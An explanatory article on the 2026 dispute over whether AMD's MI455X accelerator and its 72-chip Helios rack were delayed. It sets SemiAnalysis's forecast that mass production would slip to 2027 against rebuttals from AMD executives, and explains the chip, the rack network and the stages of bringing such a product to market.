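# The dispute over whether AMD's MI455X AI chip was delayed

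## The MI455X, the Helios rack and the stages of bringing them to market

The Instinct MI455X is an artificial-intelligence chip for large data centres, which the American company AMD launched in July 2026. It is mainly used in Helios, a cabinet-sized system in which 72 of the chips work as one machine. On 16 February 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a long benchmark report, *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026). In one sentence, the firm wrote that "manufacturing delays" would hold back Helios's mass production and its first work for real users until the second quarter of 2027. Anush Elangovan, AMD's vice president of software development, replied on X, "BS. Right on target for H2 2026" (quoted in Killian, *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch*). *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD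 told analysts in November that it had started shipping the chip in volume in the third quarter.

For a product like Helios, "production", "ramp" and "shipping" can each refer to several things, and how much these statements conflict depends on which meaning each one uses.

### Why AMD needed a whole rack

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training or running a language model. AMD's and Nvidia's accelerators descend from graphics chips, so the industry still calls them GPUs. A language model produces its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to AMD's white paper on the MI455X, generating a single token with a large model takes trillions of computations and hundreds of billions of requests to memory.

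Nvidia leads the AI chip market by a wide margin, and AMD is its nearest rival in GPUs. Neither company owns a chip factory, so both rely on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to make their chips. AMD's schedule therefore depends partly on TSMC's and on the firms that supply memory, switches and cabinets.

Before 2026, AMD's main weakness was the connections between its chips. Its previous accelerator, the MI355X, could exchange data at full speed only with the seven others in its own server. To reach a chip in another server, it had to use Ethernet at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. *AMD Advancing AI* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) compares this with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet in which each of 72 chips can send data to any other at 900 gigabytes per second, 18 times as fast. A true rack-scale system has one fast network joining every accelerator in the cabinet, and the vendor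 sells it as a single product. AMD marketed a cabinet of 128 MI355X chips as "rack scale", but Chen and colleagues were scathing about this because the cabinet held sixteen ordinary eight-chip servers with no fast network between them.

Eight chips became too few because of the way developers now build large models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks ("experts"), and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that SemiAnalysis uses as a test case, has 256 experts per layer and sends each token to eight. If the model is spread over eight chips, each chip must hold 32 experts per layer. With 64 chips, each holds only four, which frees memory for more users' conversations and lets each chip do more work with every expert it loads. However, tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts and back again at each layer,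 and slow links between chips cancel out the gain.

Patel and colleagues measured the effect on Nvidia hardware. At 60 tokens per second per user, a chip in the 72-chip rack produced slightly less than three times as many tokens as a chip of the same generation in an eight-chip server. At 130 tokens per second per user, the advantage almost vanished, because a system running that fast serves few people at a time and the work fits on eight chips. So the rack mainly benefits companies that serve large models to many users at once, and those companies place the largest orders. In February 2026, Nvidia, Google and Amazon had rack-scale systems in service, but AMD did not.

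### The chip and the cabinet

The MI455X is a package of many pieces of silicon. AMD's white paper lists eight compute dies, which do the arithmetic and are made on N2, TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Other dies, made on TSMC's older 3-nanometre process, hold cache memory and connections. Twelve stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, sit around these dies. Each stack is a pile of memory chips holding 36 gigabytes, placed right beside the processor. The chip therefore has 432 gigabytes of this memory and can read it at up to 23.3 terabytes per second, compared with 288 gigabytes at 8 terabytes per second for the MI355X. TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging method joins all the pieces, which together contain 320 billion transistors.

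A Helios rack holds 18 compute trays. Each tray carries four MI455X chips and one of AMD's EPYC server processors, an ordinary CPU that feeds the accelerators and coordinates them. The totals follow:

- 18 trays × 4 accelerators = 72 accelerators
- 72 × 432 gigabytes = 31,104 gigabytes, or about 31 terabytes of HBM4
- 72 × 23.3 terabytes per second = about 1,680 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth

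Six more trays, which hold only network switches and their controls, sit between the upper nine trays and the lower nine. Copper cables run down the back of the cabinet, and liquid cools the trays. The cabinet is 1.2 metres wide. It follows Open Rack Wide, a double-width format that AMD worked on with Meta, according to The Next Platform's *AMD Says “Helios” Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track* (2026).

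*AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) describes the chip as AMD's first GPU for rack-scale use and notes that the number of chips in one pod rose from 8 to 72 in a single generation.

### The network inside the rack

The scale-up network connects the accelerators inside one rack and lets each read and write the others' memory. The scale-out network connects racks to each other, and chips use it to exchange messages rather than share memory. An MI455X has 3.6 terabytes per second of scale-up bandwidth, counting both directions, and 0.6 terabytes per second of scale-out bandwidth.

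The scale-up bandwidth follows from the rack's layout. The six switch trays hold two switches each, twelve in all. Each accelerator has three links to every switch, or 36 in total, and each link carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction. That gives each accelerator 14,400 gigabits, or 1.8 terabytes, per second each way. Because all 72 accelerators connect to all twelve switches, data travels between any two chips through exactly one switch.

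Chips on such a network need a common protocol, a set of rules for requesting and delivering data. Nvidia has its own proprietary protocol, NVLink. Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink) is the open alternative. The UALink Consortium (2025), which represents more than 85 companies, including AMD, published version 1.0 of the specification in April 2025. That version allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one pod.

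A native UALink network needs switch chips that handle UALink, and in 2025 none were on track to be ready in time. Chen and colleagues wrote that June that the ones Marvell and Astera Labs were developing would not be ready by late 2026. AMD instead sent the accelerators' memory traffic through standard Ethernet switches, in this case Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* also attributes this choice to the lack of UALink switch chips. AMD calls the approach UALink over Ethernet, or UALoE.

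Chen and colleagues objected to the name, arguing that AMD had simply relabelled its in-house protocol, Infinity Fabric, and that the result "is not real UALink". The white paper partly supports them, since it states that the UALoE links use the Infinity Fabric protocol. The hardware matters more to the schedule than the label does, because using Ethernet switches meant AMD did not have to wait for a kind of chip that nobody had yet brought to market. The name "MI455X UALoE72" in the February report combines the chip, the network and the number of chips. *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (Shilov, 2026) likewise tied UALoE to the first Helios systems only.

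### MI400, MI450 and MI455X

AMD and the press have used several names for the same hardware, and one of them changed its meaning in November 2026.

The MI455X is the chip in AMD's MI400 Series that went into the first Helios racks. Another chip in the series, the MI430X, is for scientific computing, which needs more precise arithmetic than AI does.

The name "MI450" is ambiguous. In the first half of 2026 Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, used it for the Helios accelerator. In a statement quoted in Wccftech's *AMD Has Begun Sampling MI450 GPUs*, she mentioned samples of "MI450 GPUs" together with Helios production shipments. In February, however, The Next Platform listed the MI450 and the MI455X as two separate parts. Then on 12 November AMD introduced a chip called the MI450X. According to *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026), it keeps the MI455X's core compute and memory speed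 but has only eight stacks of HBM4 and 288 gigabytes, for buyers whose models fit in less memory. A statement about the "MI450" from before 12 November therefore concerns the MI455X, the chip at issue in the February dispute, and not the MI450X.

### From first silicon to production tokens

The chip and the rack go through most of the following stages separately, and one can be well ahead of the other. In February, for example, Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays* cited the investment bank Evercore as saying that the chips for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's competing 2026 system, were already in mass production, while Nvidia still had to finalise the rack and qualify it with customers before it could ship in volume.

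First silicon means the first chips of a new design to come back from the factory, which engineers then test for faults. A wafer takes months to pass through a leading-edge factory, so a fault that firmware cannot work around and that requires a change to the circuits adds months to the schedule. People outside AMD and TSMC learn that first silicon has arrived only when it is announced. Su had shown first silicon of the MI400 generation by late February 2026, as Forrest Norrod, the head of AMD's data-centre business, reminded investors on a call reported by The Next Platform. Work on the rack can begin before first silicon arrives. Doug Huang, who leads AMD's platform engineering, said on the same call that his teams fit the trays with hot plates that give off as much heat as the future processors, so they can test the cooling and the mechanical fit before any real chip exists.

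Next, AMD gives engineering samples to a few large customers for testing. The samples may run below the final speed or have known faults, but customers use them to start adapting their software. The people who handle them have usually signed confidentiality agreements, so the public learns of sampling when the vendor chooses to mention it. In the statement quoted by Wccftech, Su said that sampling had begun and that production shipments would come in the second half of the year.

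In customer qualification, the buyer runs its own models on the system for weeks and counts errors, crashes and overheating parts. If the results are bad, the vendor may have to change firmware, a circuit board or a cable, after which the buyer tests again. The buyer needs a complete rack for this, because many faults appear only when all 72 accelerators are exchanging data. Qualification can also run alongside manufacture. In its launch announcement of 23 July 2026, AMD (2026) described Helios as "now in production" and also reported that Meta had begun to test and validate its workloads on Helios racks in preparation for a large deployment.

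In low-volume production, the factory makes the first sellable units while engineers are still correcting the process. Their main concern is yield, the share of units that pass their tests. In a package as complicated as the MI455X, one bad joint can waste a set of expensive working parts, so companies avoid raising volume before they know why units fail. The factory, its suppliers and AMD can see the yield figures. A company at this stage can truthfully say its product is in production.

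The mass production ramp is the increase from those small numbers to the quantities customers have ordered. It has no clear start date, so it is easy to argue about when it began. All the suppliers have to increase output together, because a rack can't be sold if it lacks its switches, cables or accelerators. AMD does not assemble the racks itself. It bought the server maker ZT Systems for its engineers, in a deal worth $4.9 billion, and then sold ZT's factories to the contract manufacturer Sanmina for $3 billion. The Next Platform is "reasonably certain" that Sanmina builds the first Helios racks. Workers there test every component, test again after assembly, and test the complete rack before it leaves. Huang said factories had become "extensions to the labs", because there is no longer time to finish development before manufacturing starts.

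AMD and its suppliers each see their part of a production ramp, and outside analysts piece it together, with varying accuracy, from conversations with suppliers and customers. In July 2026, the Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported AMD's announcement, with shipments still to come "in the coming months". A day later, SemiAnalysis published *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), with a subtitle that included the words "Helios MI455X Production Ramp Hell". These descriptions can both be true, because production can have begun while the ramp goes badly.

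Killian, writing about Elangovan's posts in February, pointed out that chip companies use "shipment" for anything from early test silicon to deliveries at full commercial volume, and that it can also cover chips on their way to a partner for final assembly. The last meaning is the important one for Helios, because AMD can ship accelerators to a rack builder weeks or months before the builder ships a finished rack. A delivery of 7,200 MI455X chips is enough for at most 100 racks, and none can be completed until the other parts arrive. According to Kovar, Su distinguished between the two stages in her November remarks, giving the third quarter for volume shipments of the chip and the fourth for the first systems from HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and other partners.

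AMD's newest server CPU, code-named Venice, is a simpler product that shows the usual time between these stages. AMD began shipping it for revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and expected the first servers from other manufacturers in the fourth. Cloud companies planned to rent it out in early 2027. On that schedule, ordinary cloud customers would be able to use the chip about two quarters after AMD's first sale.

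Installation at the customer's data centre requires floor space for a double-width cabinet, enough electricity, a liquid-cooling circuit and a scale-out network. If the building is late, finished racks stand in storage, a delay unrelated to AMD's manufacturing. The customer and its contractors can see how far the work has got. A rack that a company describes as "online" has power and a connection but may still be running tests.

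Under US rules, a company recognises revenue when control of the goods passes to the buyer, and the contract determines when that is. AMD can therefore recognise revenue before installation and, if it sells accelerators to a rack builder, before the rack is even built. This is the only stage at which auditors check what the company reports. Investors see the result every quarter, but Peddie notes that AMD publishes no unit sales for its accelerators and combines their revenue with that of its server CPUs. It is therefore worth checking whether a report means the chip or the rack. Hsiao (2026), in *AMD expands server CPU ambitions*, wrote in November of the first revenue shipments of Helios systems, which is a different milestone from the first revenue shipments of the MI455X.

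The last stage is production tokens, the output that an installed system generates for real users or real work. A working rack needs reliable, fast software to reach this stage, and AMD's software record gives reason to expect a gap. AMD launched the MI355X in June 2025. Eight months later, Patel and colleagues found that the current official version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, still crashed with hard errors on that chip. They also found that AMD's engineers had almost doubled its throughput on one DeepSeek R1 set-up in less than two months through software changes alone. An operator that expects such crashes or such large improvements will wait a while before serving paying customers. Chatbot users can't tell which company's chip produced an answer, so only the operators and whomever they tell will know the date of the first production tokens, one of the two things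 that SemiAnalysis put in the second quarter of 2027.

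## SemiAnalysis's case that mass production would slip to 2027

SemiAnalysis made its claim in passing, in one sentence of *InferenceX v2*, a very long article about how fast existing chips run language models. The sentence comes in the middle of a passage about Nvidia, after Patel and colleagues calculate how much bandwidth Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets offer for the money and name the three companies with rack-scale systems in service. They then return to comparing Nvidia's chips.

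That sentence has four parts:

- Engineering samples and low-volume production of the Helios rack would come in the second half of 2026.
- The mass production ramp would come in the second quarter of 2027.
- The first production tokens would come in the same quarter.
- The cause of the wait was "manufacturing delays".

Patel and colleagues did not say what had gone wrong, whether the problem was in the chip or the rack, how many racks they would count as mass production, or how they knew. Only paying subscribers can read the last section of the article, but it is unlikely to contain these details, because its heading describes a cost comparison of seven products that do not include the MI455X.

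The wording is also imprecise about timing. According to the sentence, the ramp and the tokens "will only be generated" on Helios "by Q2 2027". "Only" suggests that nothing would happen sooner, while "by" normally sets a latest date. Reporters took it to mean "not before the second quarter", which is the natural reading. AMD's own target was a six-month window, so on that reading the slip could be anywhere from three months (the end of December 2026 to the start of April 2027) to a year (the start of July 2026 to the end of June 2027).

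In February, SemiAnalysis partly revised its own forecast. Ten months earlier, in *AMD 2.0*, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) had expected AMD to bring a rack-scale system to production in the second half of 2026. The firm kept that date for the first units but moved mass production to 2027.

SemiAnalysis's forecast also went against what most analysts expected. In March, Negi (2026) reported that the consensus forecast for 2026 was still about 258,000 MI400-series chips and $7.2 billion in revenue from them, roughly a quarter of AMD's data-centre sales. That many chips would fill almost 3,600 Helios racks. Low-volume production could hardly supply them, so if SemiAnalysis was right, the consensus was much too high.

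### What later coverage added

Since the original gave so little detail, other people supplied some, and a few outlets then credited SemiAnalysis with things it had not written.

The clearest example of a cause wrongly attributed to SemiAnalysis is heat. A week after the article appeared, The Next Platform quoted the sentence in full and separately mentioned "rumors on the street" about a thermal problem in the rack's design. In late March, Machine Herald (2026), a news site that credits the piece to an AI model, wrongly said that the SemiAnalysis report had "cited potential thermal design issues". SemiAnalysis had written of "manufacturing delays", which would be an odd description of a design fault. The distinction matters because AMD's Forrest Norrod firmly denied any significant thermal issue. His denial addresses the rumour but not the cause SemiAnalysis gave, although he also rejected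 the claim of a delay.

Other coverage gave the impression that customers would get nothing in 2026. RobotDyn's *AMD's AI Ambitions Hit a Snag* mentioned low-volume production in the second half of the year but implied that customers would begin to receive hardware only later. SemiAnalysis had not written that either, and its forecast allowed for low-volume deliveries in 2026. Killian read the forecast correctly, pointing out that only mass production had moved to 2027. Racks arriving in large numbers or generating production tokens before April 2027 would refute the forecast.

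Tom's Hardware suggested UALink as a possible cause of the reported delay but said it did not know. UALink seems unlikely to be the cause, since the first racks did not need UALink switches.

Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder and the first author of its article, reportedly also blamed the N2 process. According to Zuhair's Wccftech article, *The Race for Who Has the Best AI Infrastructure Heats Up*, Patel said AMD was having difficulty with "N2 integration", so engineering samples were on track for 2026 but real token production was not. Zuhair paraphrases Patel without quoting him, so Patel's exact wording is unknown.

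Zuhair then suggests that the change to a new transistor design in N2 causes tiny defects and so keeps early output low. This explanation is Zuhair's own, though readers could easily take it for Patel's. A transistor's gate switches the current in a channel on and off. In the older design, called FinFET, the gate touches the channel on three sides. In N2 it surrounds the channel completely, which controls the current better but is harder to make. Zuhair's explanation is plausible for the MI455X's compute dies. Shan and colleagues later wrote that AMD was the first company to ship 2-nanometre data-centre chips and that every competing accelerator used the previous generation, so AMD could not draw on anyone else's experience with large AI chips on N2.

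Zuhair also suggests that the new transistors make the chip's fast external links harder to build, but those links are on separate dies, which TSMC makes on its older 3-nanometre process.

If Patel did blame N2, he was saying the problem was in the chip. But in July his firm praised AMD's silicon and blamed the slow ramp mainly on cables and electrical links in the rack. Either the main obstacle had changed in five months, or the N2 explanation was wrong or incomplete.

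### How SemiAnalysis could have known

When Shan and colleagues criticised the pace of Helios production in July, they cited "supply chain checks" and engineering analysis from first principles as their methods. Patel and colleagues named no method in February, but their claim is the kind that such work produces.

In a supply-chain check, an analyst asks people at the companies that make or assemble the parts what they are due to deliver and when, and compares the answers. Helios is well suited to this because many firms contribute to it. Broadcom supplies the switch chips, Molex makes some of the cables inside the trays, and a contract manufacturer assembles the racks. If AMD postponed delivery of the switch chips by two quarters, Broadcom's staff would know at once, as would the assembler, whose workers and floor space would be idle. Investors might not find out until AMD's next quarterly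 results. AMD had published its last results on 3 February, thirteen days before the article. The Next Platform was puzzled that AMD had mentioned no delay then, but acknowledged that the delay could have arisen afterwards.

Evidence from suppliers is hard to interpret because each supplier sees little beyond its own orders. A smaller order for cables may mean that racks are late, that AMD has found a second cable maker, or that a customer's building isn't ready. An analyst would need to hear of the same shift from several unconnected suppliers to rule out any of these explanations, and even then could rule out only some.

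In July, Shan and colleagues used first-principles analysis, which means working out from a product's design what must be true of it. They concluded that the small silicon bridges joining the MI455X's dies contain working circuits as well as wires. Their evidence was a test device TSMC had shown at a conference. It had the same unusual layout as AMD's chip, with two base dies, twelve stacks of HBM4 and two input-output dies.

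SemiAnalysis had published a warning about the schedule well before February 2026. AMD wanted the MI455X's 144 external data lanes to support several standards at different speeds, so that customers could build many kinds of system around the chip. In June 2025 Chen and colleagues called this "an incredibly hard engineering path fraught with engineering risk". The firm had therefore already published a reason to expect trouble when it made its February claim, though it did not cite it. A year after the warning, Shan and colleagues offered the same flexibility as one possible reason why the signals inside Helios were weak.

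SemiAnalysis also knows AMD's engineers unusually well. It published a harsh review of AMD's software in December 2024, and Lisa Su contacted the firm within hours. According to Patel and colleagues in *AMD 2.0*, SemiAnalysis's staff took her through dozens of bug reports the next morning, and she spent an hour and a half questioning them and her own engineers. For the February 2026 benchmark, the firm ran tests on close to 1,000 GPUs, and dozens of AMD engineers helped find and fix faults. In the benchmark article, SemiAnalysis thanked both Su and Elangovan, who then dismissed its sentence about Helios.

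By July the firm knew a good deal about AMD's internal plans. Shan and colleagues reported that AMD's software teams would get 2,000 more MI355X chips that month, and that AMD had missed its July target for nightly public software tests on the MI455X and moved the target to October.

All of this is evidence of SemiAnalysis's competence, but most of it concerns software and chips that were already on sale. The February benchmark did not include the MI455X. However well SemiAnalysis knew AMD's programmers, it would have needed sources in the supply chain to learn how many working packages TSMC gets from a wafer.

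### Its record on AMD

SemiAnalysis has praised AMD as well as written rudely about it, which suggests that its criticism does not come from simple dislike. In June 2022, Patel (2022) wrote in *AMD* that the company had been "absolutely crushing it" for years and praised its culture of execution. SemiAnalysis's opinion of AMD was lowest in December 2024, when, by its own later account, it gave AMD a "0% chance" of closing the gap with Nvidia in AI accelerators. It criticized AMD's software as broken, after its staff had spent five months trying to get the software working with AMD's help.

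Four months later, SemiAnalysis changed its mind. In *AMD 2.0*, Patel and colleagues described a company with a new sense of urgency and wrote that its 2026 rack could compete with Nvidia's "if executed properly". Shan and colleagues recalled that most investors were gloomy about AMD at the time and thought SemiAnalysis far too optimistic. By July 2026 they gave AMD "a great chance of success", provided that it dealt with two risks, the slow production of Helios racks and a shortage of stable test machines for its programmers. The February claim thus came from analysts whose opinion of AMD was rising, and the February article also contains compliments, such as the finding that the MI355X matched an Nvidia rival on certain tests.

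SemiAnalysis has also reported delays at Nvidia. In July, Shan and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had demanded faster HBM4 than the industry standard, which forced memory makers to rework their chips and held up output of Rubin, the GPU in the Vera Rubin system. The firm has also admitted to being too sceptical. In 2024 it questioned Nvidia's promise that its new rack would be up to 30 times as fast as the older H100 chip, arguing that Nvidia had compared the old chip's worst case with a reasonable case for the new one. Its own tests in February 2026 found a gain of up to 98 times, and Patel and colleagues conceded that Nvidia had promised too little.

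SemiAnalysis's earlier schedule predictions are better evidence than its fair-mindedness, since a fair-minded forecaster can still be wrong about dates. The clearest example is from June 2025, when Chen and colleagues wrote that UALink switches would not be ready by late 2026 and that AMD's rack would use Broadcom's Ethernet switches. The timing was the harder part to predict, because AMD had already announced a protocol that runs over Ethernet. In February 2026 Jitendra Mohan, chief executive of Astera Labs, one of the two switch developers Chen and colleagues had named, told investors that his company would be ready for the first customer ramps in 2027. Tom's Hardware, which reported his remark, was still describing the move to Ethernet as a change from what people had expected. SemiAnalysis had the answer eight months before much of the press. Its February claim that mass production would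 slip to 2027 also depended on when suppliers would be ready.

The April 2025 forecast was also right about timing. AMD announced in July 2026 that Helios was in production, which was within the window SemiAnalysis had given fifteen months earlier. *AMD 2.0* was less accurate about the details, describing versions of the rack with 64 and 128 chips when AMD went on to build one with 72. Chen and colleagues had the right number by June 2025.

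The firm also says it warned for a year that few customers would buy the MI325X, an earlier AMD accelerator. That chip began shipping in the second quarter of 2025, about three quarters after the Nvidia product it was meant to compete with and just as Nvidia's next generation reached mass production. AMD sold very few, according to *AMD 2.0*. The episode shows how badly trailing a rival by three quarters can hurt sales in this market, and why a forecast that Helios would slip into 2027 drew so much attention.

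The other success concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Shan and colleagues wrote that their paid forecasting model had listed Anthropic as a future AMD customer three months before July 2026. Anthropic then announced that it would deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD's *AAI 2026* added that its engineers would adopt Claude widely. If the firm's dating is right, it heard about a very large order well before the public did. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the earlier notice went to subscribers and the firm mentioned it on social media only a week before the article.

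SemiAnalysis's two correct schedule predictions are too few to establish a success rate, and it chose which of its other successes to mention. Even so, its record gave AMD's investors reason to take the February sentence seriously.

### What the claim lacks

In the rest of *InferenceX v2*, SemiAnalysis lets readers check its work. The benchmark's code is open, and its test runs are public. When Patel and colleagues complained about AMD's software, they listed the versions that crashed and cited a named maintainer of vLLM, who had written that he had no working MI355X for his automated tests. AMD's engineers could look into each complaint and fix the problem or dispute it. The sentence about Helios comes with no such evidence, so Elangovan could only contradict it, and readers without contacts in Taiwan had to choose whom to believe.

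Keeping sources secret is reasonable, because a supplier's employee who talks about a customer's orders is probably breaking a contract and could lose their job. But the secrecy leaves readers unable to tell whether the claim came from one person or ten, whether those people worked on the chip or on the rack, and how old their information was. Production problems change quickly, so a fault that threatened the schedule in January might have had a fix by the time the article appeared.

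Patel and colleagues also wrote "will" where the evidence can hardly have justified more than "probably". They were predicting how a company would manage with a type of machine it had never built, more than thirteen months ahead. A range of dates or a rough probability would have let readers judge the forecast more fairly afterwards.

SemiAnalysis sells industry models and research, with separate products on accelerators and memory, chip factories, and data centres. An investor who learns before others that AMD's revenue will arrive two quarters late can make a lot of money, and Elangovan's "BS" was a reply to an investor discussing the report. The firm has a reason to publish striking forecasts that differ from the consensus, since they advertise its research, but it also has a reason to be right, because clients who lose money on its advice can cancel. Nothing in the public record suggests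 that SemiAnalysis made the claim in bad faith. But detailed evidence about suppliers' orders is close to what its clients pay for, so the firm had a commercial motive to publish its conclusion and withhold any supporting evidence.

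## AMD's case that the chip was on schedule

AMD had publicly promised a 2026 launch before SemiAnalysis cast doubt on it. After 16 February, Anush Elangovan briefly repeated the promise on X. Within days Forrest Norrod, the head of AMD's data-centre business, told investors on a call that AMD would ramp Helios in high volume before the end of the year. Doug Huang, who led the engineering of the rack, explained on the same call how AMD had prepared for the ramp.

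### What Lisa Su had said by early February

At its Financial Analyst Day on 11 November, AMD (2025) said it aimed to make Helios available in the third quarter of 2026. On 5 January, Lisa Su gave the opening keynote of CES, the annual electronics fair in Las Vegas. She showed a Helios rack, a compute tray and an MI455X, and said Helios was exactly on track to launch later that year, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD CES 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) also reported her assurance about the launch.

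The audience could see that AMD had a chip package and a cabinet to put it in, but not whether the chip worked or how many chips AMD had. AMD's press release (2026) called the showing "an early look".

Su gave investors more detail on 3 February, when AMD reported its results for 2025. In AlphaStreet's *Advanced Micro Devices Inc (AMD) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), she said the MI450 series, the name she then used for the Helios accelerator, was "right on track for a second half launch and beginning of production". She expected revenue to start in the third quarter and reach "significant volume" in the fourth. She also said the first deliveries to OpenAI, which had agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators over several years, were on schedule to begin in the second half.

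Joe Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked the question closest to the later dispute. He pointed out that AMD's competitor had struggled the year before to turn finished chips into racks, and asked whether AMD had built racks in advance to avoid the same problems. Su replied that AMD had already done a lot of testing on both the silicon and the rack, and summed up the results as "So far so good". She said customers were suggesting things to test so that much of the testing could run in parallel.

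Moore also asked when AMD would count the revenue, and Su said it would do so when it shipped to the rack builder. Her forecast for the third and fourth quarters therefore described accelerator shipments from AMD, and customers might still wait until 2027 for many of the finished racks.

Su also discussed supply, since a shortage of parts could have delayed manufacturing. She said AMD had spent the past couple of years planning for a large production ramp and was working several years ahead with its wafer and high-bandwidth memory suppliers. *AMD flags 2H26 turning point as MI450 shipments stay on track* also reported that she was confident supply would not limit deliveries. By then, two server makers had announced that they would sell Helios racks, HPE in December and Lenovo in January.

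These statements show that AMD did not invent its schedule to rebut SemiAnalysis. They also show that "on track" had become a looser standard. In November AMD had named a single quarter for availability, but by February its executives were usually speaking of the second half, so AMD could miss its November target by three months and still be on track.

### Elangovan's posts on X

The technology press quoted three of Elangovan's posts about the SemiAnalysis report. In the longest, which Killian cites, he wrote that the MI455X was "right on target for shipments in 2H 2026" and added "irrespective of what SemiAnalysis says". In his later "BS" post, he quoted an investor's post about the report, so he was reacting to someone else's account of the forecast. If that account put the whole launch in 2027, Elangovan could call it BS without contradicting SemiAnalysis, which expected the first units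 in 2026.

In the third post, quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote "Well, your assessment is still wrong", followed by "On target for 2H 2026". The article does not name the person he was answering. "Your assessment" best fits someone at SemiAnalysis, and "still" suggests that the two had already argued about it.

Elangovan did not mention volume in any of the three statements. Killian's most generous reading was that Elangovan meant AMD would ship finished MI455X chips to customers in the second half of the year. SemiAnalysis's forecast of low-volume production in 2026 was also consistent with such shipments.

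He led AMD's artificial-intelligence group, which he joined when AMD bought Nod.ai, a company he had co-founded and run. According to The Engineering Leadership Podcast's *AMD’s unified hardware + software strategy & building an open-source AI ecosystem* (2025), his background was in compilers, operating systems and network security, and at AMD he was responsible for AI software and for helping customers use it. Arguing with critics on X was close to being part of his job. In 2025 SemiAnalysis called him AMD's "AI Software Czar" and said he concentrated on talking to outside developers on "Tech Twitter" and at events.

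As a head of software, Elangovan would know when early chips arrived and how well they ran, because his programmers need them to write and test their code. He would probably also hear of a two-quarter delay, because it would move his own deadlines. He had much less reason to follow how many packages passed their tests at TSMC, or how many racks a factory could finish in a week. Other people ran that side of the project. CRN's *AMD Hires AWS Executive As Lead Engineer For ‘Helios’ AI Server Rack* reported that AMD had hired Arvind Balakumar from Amazon's cloud business in November 2025 to head the engineering of Helios. Elangovan's posts are therefore fair evidence that AMD's internal schedule still gave the second half of 2026, but weak evidence about the factories.

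### Norrod's answer to investors

Norrod, who was responsible for the whole product, answered at greater length on a call hosted by New Street Research, an investment research firm. The Next Platform listened in partly because of the reported delay. By then the rumour of a thermal problem in the rack was also circulating.

Norrod said he had no idea where the thermal story came from. He said AMD had "no significant thermal issue" and that the risk in the thermal design, from single components up to the full rack, "was retired quite some time ago". Engineers call a risk retired once they have tested or redesigned the part enough that they no longer expect it to delay the project. The word "significant" leaves room for small problems, but Norrod otherwise denied the story completely.

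Norrod denied the rumour about heat, but he did not deny the manufacturing delays that SemiAnalysis had blamed. A well-cooled rack can still be late if too few chips pass their tests, so he could be right about heat even if SemiAnalysis was right about the schedule.

He then turned to what he called the "meta question" of when the ramp would come. He said that the silicon and the complete system were both as ready as AMD had expected at that point, and that he was very confident Helios would ramp "in high volume" in the second half of 2026.

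Norrod's statement does contradict SemiAnalysis, which had put the mass production ramp in the second quarter of 2027. It was also a bolder promise than any of Elangovan's, since it covered volume as well as timing. Because Norrod spoke of Helios, AMD could not keep the promise just by sending accelerators to a rack builder, though it could meet Su's revenue forecast that way. The Next Platform accepted his answer, writing "So that is that", but he did not say how many racks would count as high volume, and he did not discuss yield in the answer it printed.

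### How AMD rehearsed the rack

Huang came to AMD from ZT Systems, a server maker he had co-founded. AMD announced its purchase of ZT in August 2024 and completed it in March 2025, as CRN's *AMD To Sell ZT Systems’ Server Manufacturing Unit To Sanmina For $3B* reports. When AMD sold the factories to Sanmina, it kept the design teams and the staff who help customers install systems. ZT's engineers had developed rack-scale machines before Helios.

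That kind of experience is valuable because a company can be very good at chips and still fail to bring a rack-scale system to market. The Next Platform reports that Nvidia's first rack-scale designs, planned around its earlier Hopper chips, never came to market except for one machine sold to Amazon.

Huang responded to the question of delay mainly by pointing to the hot plates that stood in for the processors before AMD had any chips. His teams could build them early because a processor's designers know its dimensions and power consumption well before the factory delivers the first working chip.

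The method works because a cooling system has to carry away the same amount of heat whether a processor or a heating element produces it. Take a tray that gives off 10 kilowatts, a round number chosen for illustration, and suppose that the water may warm by 10 degrees Celsius on its way through. One kilogram of water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules for each degree, so the tray needs:

- 10 ÷ (4.2 × 10) = about 0.24 kilograms of water per second, or 14 litres per minute

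If a pump is too weak or a hose too narrow to deliver that flow, the hot plates will overheat and the engineers will find the fault months early. They can also check that the trays slide in properly and the pipes don't leak. A plain hot plate imitates the chip itself less well, because a real processor heats unevenly and its power changes abruptly as the work changes. The final test of the cooling therefore had to wait for working silicon.

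AMD and its partners tested the shipping process before any real rack travelled, as well as testing the components and the assembled racks. A Helios rack weighs nearly 7,000 pounds (a little over three tonnes), according to ServeTheHome, and a journey by lorry could loosen a connector or crack a joint in a machine that worked at the factory. Huang called this whole approach to testing "early risk retirement".

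With stand-ins, AMD could finish most of this work while TSMC was still making the first chips. If the cooling tests, factory preparation and transport trials each took three months and were done one after another once the chips arrived, they would add nine months to the schedule. However, work done with stand-ins relies on a forecast of the final chip. If the real chip needs more power than planned, the engineers have to repeat some of the tests and perhaps change the tray.

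A manufacturer known as a new product introduction partner builds the first real racks and works out how to assemble and test them. When AMD agreed to sell ZT's factories in May 2025, it named Sanmina as "a preferred" partner of this kind for its racks (AMD, 2025). That supports The Next Platform's belief that Sanmina built the first Helios systems, although AMD could have had other such partners. If Sanmina did build them, the people assembling the first racks had until recently been colleagues of the people who designed them, which should have made faults quicker to report and correct.

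### What a rehearsal could not find

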